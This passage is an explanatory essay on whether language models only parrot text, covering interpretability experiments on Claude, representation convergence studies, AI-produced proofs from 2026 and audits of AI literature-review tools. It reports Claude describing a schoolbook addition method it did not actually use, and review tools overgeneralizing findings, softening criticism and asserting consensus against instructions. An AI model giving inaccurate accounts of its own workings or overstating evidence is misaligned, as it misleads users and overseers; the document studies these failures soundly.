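The same study found that Claude reuses one calculation in very different settings. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the rough size of the total while another works out the last digit. One of these features responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. It is also active when Claude predicts the year in some academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. It is hard to see how a stored phrase about sums could produce that result.

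When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but the model had used a different one. It had borrowed the explanation from text but not the calculation, so the "stochastic parrot" description fits in a limited sense.

### Entities and their attributes

Evan Hernandez and colleagues found in 2023 that a simple mathematical function can sometimes approximate how a language model connects a thing to a fact about it. Their function for "plays instrument" turns a model's representation of Miles Davis into its representation of a trumpet. This shows that the link is easy to compute, but it doesn't show that the model computes it that way in every context.

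A model also has to keep track of new links between people and their attributes, such as which of two strangers in a story lives in Rome. As Millière and Buckner explain, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models add a kind of matching label to the activations for a person and for that person's attribute. The model couldn't have memorized these pairings from its training text, because they are new in the story.

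Anthropic's researchers went further in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the direction in a layer's activations that makes a given word more likely, either immediately or later in the text. For a word *w*, that direction is

*v*(*w*) = *J*ᵀ*u*(*w*),

where *u*(*w*) is the list of numbers that the final layer uses to score *w*. *J* records how small changes in the chosen layer affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. The averaging separates a general readiness to produce the word from whatever the model is doing in one particular text.

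When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of exchange on 50 two-step questions produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

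The direction for "spider" might already partly encode the number 8, in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model was using the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

The researchers then swapped France for China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and every answer changed to the right one for China. This is good evidence that the model uses a common representation of the country for several kinds of question, rather than a separate association for each sentence. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. *J-Space*, an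 explanation on the Hugging Face website, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

### Planning a rhyme

When Claude continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected Claude to choose each word without regard to later ones and find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

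Suppressing the feature for "rabbit" made Claude write a different line that ended in "habit", and words in the middle of the line changed too. The intervention worked only at the line break. Injecting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems made the next line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed them or because Claude doesn't always plan.

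The 2026 study confirmed the effect by a different method. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", Claude ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so its choice of the earlier word depended on one it had not yet written.

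The chess engine Leela also looks ahead, but it learned a game with fixed rules. These experiments show that a language model can do something similar when writing ordinary verse. Choosing a rhyme is much simpler than working out the consequences of a series of actions.

### Features shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The English and Chinese versions have no characters in common, yet 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the calculation were active in all three languages. The researchers then changed one part of the calculation at a time.

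| What they changed | What the model produced |
|---|---|
| "Opposite" to "synonym" | A word meaning something like "small", in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" to "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| The language of the prompt | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

For the first two changes, features taken from an English prompt also worked in the French and Chinese prompts. Replacing "opposite" with "synonym" required activating the feature at about six times its ordinary level. English seems to be the default language, because the shared features favour English words more strongly than French or Chinese ones.

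To find out how general this is, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between languages with different alphabets. The comparison only measured activations, without changing them, but it suggests that the pattern extends beyond the three-language example.

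### Do different models arrive at the same geometry?

If text reflects the structure of the world, a model trained on text and a model trained on pictures might arrange concepts in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models of all kinds are converging on one shared representation as they improve. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, because it treats text and pictures as different shadows of the same world.

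One measure of agreement uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the *k* pictures that a vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they find the *k* captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score is

*s* = (number of items in both lists) / *k*,

averaged over all the pictures. If the two models arrange everything identically, the score is 1.

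Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and *k* = 10. With the same set-up, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, got a score of 0.135, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. When they increased the number of pictures to 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. This was still far above chance, which also falls as pictures are added, but almost none of the nearest neighbours matched. Neighbours continued to match between two vision models or two language models.

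A small collection may contain only one other car, so both models have to choose it. In a large collection with thousands of cars, the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models form the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

They also found that the trend predicted by the hypothesis, in which better language models agree more with vision models, no longer held. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But they too found much less agreement between language and vision models than between models of the same kind.

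Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of similarities between every pair of items and gives a score of 1 when the tables are proportional. It can be misleading because models that share a design may be alike before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random parameters scored 0.864 against one another and trained ones only 0.612, so training had made them less alike by this measure.

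Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared language models using the word directions from Anthropic's method instead of the activations. Late layers of models from different families had a similarity score of 0.78, against 0.57 when the researchers randomized the layers and kept only the models' final word scores. On this measure, training brought the models closer together.

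Murphy and Brostow also ran an intervention, which earlier comparisons mostly lacked. Using 1,446 words, they found the rotation that best mapped a text-only model's directions for those words onto the corresponding directions in Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images. A rotation preserves angles and distances, so it can match the two sets only if they have roughly the same shape. They then took the difference between the text-only model's directions for "elephant" and "dog", which they had not used to find the rotation, and applied the same rotation to it. When they added the result to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model answered that the photograph showed an elephant. When the photograph contained two dogs and they changed the representation of only one half, the answer changed for that half alone in 92% of such tests.

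Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore also used image classifiers trained without text, only to sort pictures into 1,000 numbered categories. Directions from language models still pushed the classifiers towards the right category, but with only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two thirds of that effect also went to closely related categories. It probably helped that people had chosen the categories, since the method found no such match for vision models trained without labels.

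These experiments suggest that text carries information about the world, because a model trained only on text could not otherwise have learned an arrangement that fits one learned from images. They support a limited version of Anders Søgaard's argument that the structure of language could determine what its words stand for. A model seems to learn from text roughly how elephants relate to other things, but much less about how elephants differ from one another.

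The experiments also don't show that structure alone is enough, because Murphy and Brostow supplied the 1,446 matches between words. Julian Michael's octopus likewise needed a few examples on land. Other researchers have matched images to words without any known pairs, but only for small sets of categories.

### Truth, logic and the unexplained majority

A probe that could tell whether a model represents a statement as true could serve as a lie detector. Millière and Buckner report that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) trained popular probes of this kind on true and false statements, then tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes did worse than chance on the negations.

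A probe can do worse than chance if it has learned a feature that usually accompanies truth. For example, a probe that responds to simple positive sentences like those in Wikipedia might classify both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, because the sentences are so similar. It would get most negations wrong, whereas random guessing would get half of them right.

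This is a reason for caution about high probe scores, including those for maps, but it doesn't show that models have no representation of truth. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT also failed, because the researchers had chosen the wrong categories. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a belief-like state should be accurate, logically coherent, readable in the same way across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Most published probes establish accuracy but provide little evidence about the other three criteria.

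Geonhee Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can form a circuit, a set of connected parts, that solves syllogisms regardless of their subject. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override this circuit, especially when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion, so a model that has a general method won't necessarily use it. This helps explain why models judge arguments by their content, as people often do.

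Even the successful studies explain very little of a model. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Each account covers a small part of what the model does with the prompt. Their imitation network replaces neurons but not attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, so in the French example they could not see an important step from "opposite" to "large". The July 2026 method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the activity it finds accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

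That small share seems to matter only for some tasks. The 2026 researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Writing fluent Spanish therefore depends on something other than the representation Claude uses to answer questions about the language.

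### What remains of the parrot claims

The copying claim can't explain the results of these interventions. A system that spliced together stored passages would have no separate representation of Texas that researchers could replace with one of California, and nothing would lead it to answer a question about Dallas with Sacramento.

The surface-statistics claim is false for the calculations that researchers have traced and tested. Gomes and Shyam point out that the parrot description can fit a model's outputs but gives no reason to expect internal concepts that generalize, or to expect that changing one concept will change related ones. Swapping France for China did change related concepts. A sceptic could answer that these concepts are only statistical patterns, but if patterns this abstract count as surface statistics, the claim no longer rules anything out.

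The claim may still be right about much of what models do. Most of their processing remains unexplained, the Dallas answer came partly from a shortcut, and continuing a text fluently seems to need fewer of the concepts that researchers can identify. No one has shown a large model using an internal model of a whole domain, as Othello-GPT uses its board. The maps do cover a whole domain but have passed few causal tests, and the Dallas study, which passed its causal tests, covers only a few facts. All of these studies used models older than the best ones now available, so they are poor evidence about what current models lack.

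These findings barely weaken the no-meaning claim. Bender and Koller could accept that "Texas" features connect to "Austin" features and still ask what links any of them to Texas itself. The image experiments come closest to an answer, because they show that a text-only model's arrangement of words partly fits an arrangement learned from photographs. Whether a partial fit counts as a link depends on the theory of meaning. Someone who thinks meaning requires communicative intent would need a different kind of evidence, while the image experiments are unnecessary for someone who thinks words inherit their reference from the people who wrote them.

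## What the achievements and failures of deployed models show

In 2026, while researchers traced activations in older models, people used newer ones for everyday tasks and to work on famous open problems. The results cover more tasks than any laboratory test, and much harder ones, but they don't come from an experiment. Companies choose which results to announce, keep their training data secret and give the models help that outsiders can't measure, so most successes and failures have several possible explanations.

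### The Bender–Bubeck debate

In March 2025, Emily Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. According to the Computer History Museum's summary, *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that saying language models understand is an extraordinary claim, and that nobody can verify it while the training data stay hidden. In her view, giving a model text and getting text back only measures how closely the system models its training data, though it may look like a test of reasoning.

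Bubeck replied that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding, and said people have to judge it by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go. He sees understanding as a continuum and language models as both parrot and spark.

Bender's point about hidden data is a good one when a model may have seen the questions in training. It doesn't apply to previously unproved theorems, because no training text can contain their proofs. Language models proved many such theorems in 2026.

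### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is like planning a party whose guests have made demands. Each demand lists three conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Cem stays away", and at least one must hold. The problem is to find out whether any guest list satisfies every demand. With 100 guests there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists. Computer scientists had methods that avoided trying them all, but each extra guest still multiplied the worst-case running time by a fixed factor.

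About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some number *δ* above zero, every method needs at least 2ᵟⁿ steps on the hardest problems with *n* variables (the guests). Researchers have used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard too.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. As UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains, the algorithm counts every solution instead of merely reporting whether one exists, and uses only a polynomial amount of memory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, puts its running time at roughly

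exp(*n*/√(log *n*)).

Each variable therefore accounts for 1/√(log *n*) of the exponent. As *n* grows, this share eventually drops below any positive *δ*, but very slowly. Halving it requires log *n* to quadruple, for example by going from 100 variables to 100 million. The algorithm disproves the hypothesis but doesn't yet provide a faster program for practical use.

OpenAI's model found its proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic announced its own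 refutation on the same day as OpenAI.

People therefore supplied the question and decades of published research around it, while both companies credit the refutation itself to a model.

The case counts against the surface-statistics claim. Most writing about 3-SAT supported the hypothesis: hundreds of papers assumed it was true, and only a few specialists, notably Ryan Williams of MIT, publicly doubted it. A system that followed the usual associations would have been more likely to defend the hypothesis than to refute it. This evidence is indirect, however, because the proofs came from unreleased models and outside researchers can't trace the activations behind them.

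### Copies and remixes

A similar announcement a year earlier had turned out to be false. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, answered that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published answers that Bloom had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bubeck had also written that the model "found solutions", although he knew it had only found existing ones.

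That explanation doesn't work for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams would have heard of a published refutation. A result from September 2026 is harder to judge. An OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI denied the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If the model had help from someone's draft, the proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can devise.

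Researchers have also measured memorization directly, and Millière and Buckner cite three such studies from 2025. John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network the size of GPT-3 could hold about 79 gigabytes, a seventh of its 570 gigabytes of training text. Text compresses well, so GPT-3 might still have stored much of it, but developers now train models of a given size on far more text.

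USVSN Sai Prashanth and colleagues divided the passages that models reproduce word for word into three groups. Models recite some passages that appeared many times in training, reconstruct others that follow a predictable pattern, such as a list of consecutive numbers, and recollect a few that are neither common nor predictable. A model can therefore match its training text without copying it. Vishakh Padmakumar and colleagues counted how many of the short word sequences in models' stories and poems were absent from the training data. Random text would also score well on that count, so they combined it with a score for quality. On the combined measure, the models' writing was less novel than human writing.

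Bender responds to evidence that models produce new text by saying that "stochastic" always included remixing. A system that draws its tokens at random will write sentences that nobody has written before, so the description implies that models will produce new text. This is fair to the 2021 paper, which describes stitching pieces together rather than repeating them, so refuting the claim that models only copy doesn't refute Bender.

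The mathematical results do look like remixes, though demanding ones. One of OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain systems of equations it is hard to satisfy even 1% of them when a solution exists that satisfies 99%. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009. When she first read the proof, she called its central device, a way of encoding information, "completely new" and "bizarre", but after weeks of study she described it as "Hadamard with a noise test", a known code with an added test. Henry Yuen similarly writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that an AI proof of a theorem he had hoped to prove himself starts where his 2016 paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy.

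Mathematicians also build on one another's techniques, so the important word in the 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot is "haphazardly". OpenAI tried its October model on about 4,000 open problems and published solutions or partial progress on 372. Random recombination would not produce these results, because the proofs are too long to find by luck. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the Lean version of one Anthropic proof, released in November, has about 73,000 lines.

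### Does the credit belong to the language model?

A proof checker explains why mistakes don't survive, but it checks only whether a step is valid, not whether the step leads anywhere, so something else has to propose a route worth checking. This weakens the objection a sceptic could raise that the checker did the hard part by rejecting thousands of bad guesses until a good one remained. In OpenAI's account of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the proof also came a day before the Lean check.

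Systems built around a model can add much more than a checker. The prompt behind one OpenAI proof told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents running in parallel, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort. Anthropic says an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and produced a new result on a related question.

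The mathematician Levent Alpöge was involved throughout the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By his account, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied steps he had not foreseen and "far outpaced" him near the end.

Even experts sometimes don't know how much of a result came from the model and how much from the software around it. A startup called Physical Superintelligence used its own software around an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had co-authored. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know how much the software contributed.

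OpenAI's October results are the clearest evidence about a model by itself. The proofs came from the company's latest internal model, which used about three hours of computing on each problem it solved. Aaronson contrasts them with the Navier–Stokes proof, for which OpenAI used some 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. So the October results bear on whether the parrot label fits, even though Mitchell applies it only to the language model itself. When a system does use many agents, they are largely copies of the same kind of network exchanging text, and their number alone can't explain where a new idea came from.

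Post-training can draw on many mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the proofs provide little evidence about what a network can learn from predicting text alone.

### Failures alongside the proofs

OpenAI's release leaves out more than nine in ten of the problems its model attempted in October. Aaronson points out that one of the missing problems is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly, and that its absence is "surely not for lack of trying". OpenAI also retracted its claim of partial progress on the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, because of a sign error. Only some of the October results came with a Lean check, which catches such errors.

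Failing to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved is not evidence of parroting, and such failures may not last. About a month before the AI proof appeared, Yuen gave his own open problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. Some failures may come from stopping too soon. After 650 failed ideas, Claude produced something new when given another prompt and many more attempts.

Models can also do badly at tasks that sound much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, such as writing a clear paper. This may be because a mathematical argument is either valid or invalid, so post-training can reward valid ones, whereas no simple check can tell whether a paragraph will help its reader. If so, a model's skill at a task should depend on whether its answers can be checked rather than on how difficult people find it.

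The Unique Games paper fits this explanation. Moshkovitz found it "horribly written". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. The mathematics was right, but the prose around it partly imitated scholarly citation without serving its purpose. The surface-statistics claim could therefore be roughly true of some of a model's sentences and false of its reasoning a few lines later.

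OpenAI and Anthropic also select what they publish, which makes a success rate hard to estimate. The October release is more informative than most because Aaronson reports how many problems the model tried. But its success rate of one in eleven is for questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely, and much of research consists of deciding what the question is.

### Proofs and meaning

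Formal proof is the easiest of language models' achievements for a defender of the no-meaning claim to accept. Lean verifies a proof by applying rules to strings of symbols, and nobody thinks Lean understands the theorem. A system could in principle find proofs in the same way, with no link between its symbols and anything else. Someone who thinks a word's meaning lies in its inferential connections will disagree, at least about mathematics. On that theory, a model that reasons correctly with "prime number" through a long and original proof means by it what mathematicians mean. The proofs give that person more reason to credit models with mathematical understanding, but they don't help decide whether the theory is true.

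The proofs are more directly relevant to Bender's worry that there is nobody behind the text, because readers can trust a checked proof without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. In the 2025 debate, Bubeck predicted that people wouldn't accept a mathematical breakthrough by a language model until they fully understood it. But the day after the Unique Games proof was released, when hardly anyone understood it, Aaronson was already fairly sure it was correct because it came with a Lean certificate.

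In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo says he would have preferred the refutation to come from a person who could explain their thought process, which is often more valuable than the solution. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out, Lean checks the statement in the formal files, not whether that statement matches what the accompanying paper claims, so someone still has to take responsibility for what the paper says.

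## Audits of AI tools that write literature reviews

Few people who wonder whether language models understand anything will read the research, and many will instead ask an AI review tool, which searches for sources and writes a cited report. ChatGPT and Gemini each have a "Deep Research" mode that does this, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, runs a tool called Asta that reports on scientific papers. A common complaint is that these tools present one side of a dispute as settled. A tool can lose the other side when it searches, ranks what it found, reads and summarizes sources, or combines the summaries.

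### Finding the papers

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) describes how Asta turns a user's question into two searches. One looks for keywords in about 108 million abstracts, and the other looks for passages with a similar meaning in the full text of about 12 million open-access papers. If someone asks whether papers that are free to read get cited more often, a search for "open access citation advantage" will find papers that use that phrase. It could miss a paper by a critic who thinks authors simply make their best work free and who writes about "self-selection" instead.

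Papers behind a paywall are at a disadvantage too, because Asta can search only their abstracts. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa gave it ten questions, each search returned about 250 passages but never more than 19 abstracts.

General-purpose tools search the web. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces a deep-research agent to three actions: search, open a page and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The model opens some pages, searches again, and eventually writes a report from what it has collected. A page it never opens is unlikely to influence the report.

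*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this process misses. It compared five AI tools with a human-written review of research on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The review had found 102 articles containing that phrase. In the summer of 2026, the five tools received the same instructions to find such articles. OpenAI's Codex found the most, 42, and Claude's web interface found seven. Together, the five tools found 57.

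Codex and another of the tools, Anthropic's Claude Code, run on the user's own computer and can use its browser. The researchers ran both again after logging in to a university library. Codex then found 82 articles, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15. Some obstacles had nothing to do with subscriptions. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website refused Claude Code's automated requests and accepted Codex's. Without the login, Codex found eight of the society's 11 articles and Claude Code found none.

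Gaps like these could remove one side of a dispute between computer scientists, who usually post their papers online for free, and philosophers, who often publish in subscription journals and books. That didn't happen here because the search was for a phrase and not a position.

### Ranking by relevance and fame

Asta scores each passage by the words it shares with the search and by how close it is in meaning. Another model then reorders the results, and the 50 highest-ranked passages go on to the next stage. The procedure doesn't reserve places for opposing views. If 230 of 250 passages assume the citation advantage exists, the 20 sceptical ones could all rank outside the top 50.

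Some tools also rank papers by popularity. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool from Ai2 and the University of Washington that collects the ten most-cited papers for each keyword and later adds citation counts to the relevance scores. A new objection to a famous paper has few citations at first, so it ranks below the paper it criticizes unless it is clearly more relevant.

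Models favour well-known work even when nobody builds that preference in. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences and removed the sentences that cited other work. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote replacements with the same number of references, based on the surrounding sentences. All 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the originals. The models chose references with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people had chosen. The gap was much smaller in sentences that disagreed with the cited work, but in those sentences the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's.

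Asta's choices are more mixed. Of the 262 references in its ten reports, 56 had more than 100 citations and 28 had none. But three sources, the journals *Scientometrics* and *PLoS ONE* and the free online archive arXiv, supplied 29% of the references. *Scientometrics* is an obvious source because all ten questions were about the study of science itself. However, according to Ai2's records, Asta's reports across all subjects cite arXiv more than twice as often as any other source.

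Four days later, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked the same ten questions again. Between 34% and 95% of each report's original references reappeared. The least stable report, on open access and citations, had to assess how strong the evidence was, and only 13 of its 38 references reappeared. Two people who ask about the same dispute in the same week may therefore get reports based largely on different papers. They didn't check whether the conclusions also changed, and ten questions from one field are too few to show how typical this is.

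### Reading and summarizing

A tool can have every relevant paper and still misjudge what each one contributes. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. According to the human review, 18 discuss the Spanish plume at length and 84 only mention it in passing. All three tools recognized the 18, but Codex also classified 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34.

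This mistake could easily distort a report on a dispute. Researchers repeat a popular claim in passing far more often than they test it, so a tool that treats each repetition as a discussion will find many papers that seem to support the claim.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested which of two conflicting sources a model follows. The researchers collected web paragraphs that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph from each side, asked for a yes or no, and calculated how often the model's answer matched each paragraph's. Adding scientific references or using a more neutral tone didn't raise a paragraph's rate, and sometimes lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. The models, which included GPT-4,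 are now several generations old, and the yes-or-no format didn't allow them to answer that the evidence conflicted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current tools, but it shows why a website written to match people's questions might influence a model more than a careful paper does.

Summaries can also omit the details that make two findings compatible. If a treatment works in adults but not in children, one study can correctly report that it works and another that it fails. If the summaries omit the ages, the studies appear to contradict each other, and whoever combines the summaries may keep only one finding.

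In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models broaden a paper's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted three kinds of change:

- The summary drops a quantity or a restriction, so that a result about some people becomes a claim about a whole category.
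- It turns a past result ("did not increase") into a present-tense claim ("does not increase").
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

In one example, a paper on a diabetes trial concluded that a drug, at certain weekly doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option".

Six of the ten models broadened the conclusions of abstracts more often than chance would explain. For GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the abstracts. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for every model except Claude, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds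 by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with medical experts who had summarized the same 100 articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles', while the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean the models drew broad conclusions nearly five times as often. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

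Some of these overgeneralizations matter little, because a change of tense is often harmless. The experiment used models from early 2025 or before, and most of the newer models overgeneralized more than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may reward confident, widely applicable answers. If so, post-training would encourage overgeneralizing.

### Joining the summaries

Al Kalbani and colleagues next had the three tools write a synthesis of the 102 articles on ten themes, including areas of agreement and areas of disagreement. The instructions forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources showed one. NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus", and all three tools described areas of agreement more confidently than the articles justified. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written each text, rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight.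 The second expert, who had no part in the original review, gave the tools 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight.

One synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air. Several of the articles make the same mistake, but the 1968 paper that first described the pattern defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Four of the ten themes came from problems that the human reviewers had already identified, so the tools didn't have to discover that researchers disagreed. In this respect the test was easier than ordinary use, because someone new to a subject can't give a tool that help.

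Models also soften disagreement when they write individual sentences. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu and colleagues classified 19% of human-written sentences as contrasting, meaning that they criticized the cited work or set it against the citing authors' own work. For model-written sentences, the figure was 11% to 17%. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement endorsed the cited work in 12% to 31% of cases. Models replaced an endorsing sentence with a contrasting one in only 4% to 8% of cases.

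The models had to guess the missing sentence's purpose from the text around it, and guesses tend towards the most common kind of sentence, a neutral mention. This can't explain the whole result, because endorsements were almost as rare as criticisms in the human papers, at 21%, and five of the six models wrote more of them than people did. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference, which suggests that the softening happens during writing. If so, a tool may find a critical paper and still cite it as if it agreed.

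*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes how a "push-button" review reads to people who know the subject. Its researchers had Claude rate papers for relevance and then write 1,500 words based on the ones it rated highest. The review seemed competent at first. On closer reading it was vague, which made its claims hard to trace to a source, and it did a poor job of separating strong studies from weak ones.

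### One-sided answers to leading questions

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI tools take sides. It audited nine public systems with 303 questions. The results date from 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 concerned public controversies and came from ProCon, a website that presents the arguments on both sides. One example is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

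A language model labelled every statement in each answer to a debate question as for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that view and one against it. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if its tone received the highest of five confidence scores. For all 303 questions, the researchers checked whether each statement was relevant and whether any of the listed sources supported it.

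| Tool | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Relevant statements | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 22.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 12.4% | 53.6% |
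| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 90.2% |

Every tool gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. The deep-research modes were rarely overconfident in those answers, so the complaint that the tools present one side as settled mostly doesn't apply to those modes. It applies much better to Perplexity's ordinary search, which gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the debate questions and used very confident language in more than 90% of its answers.

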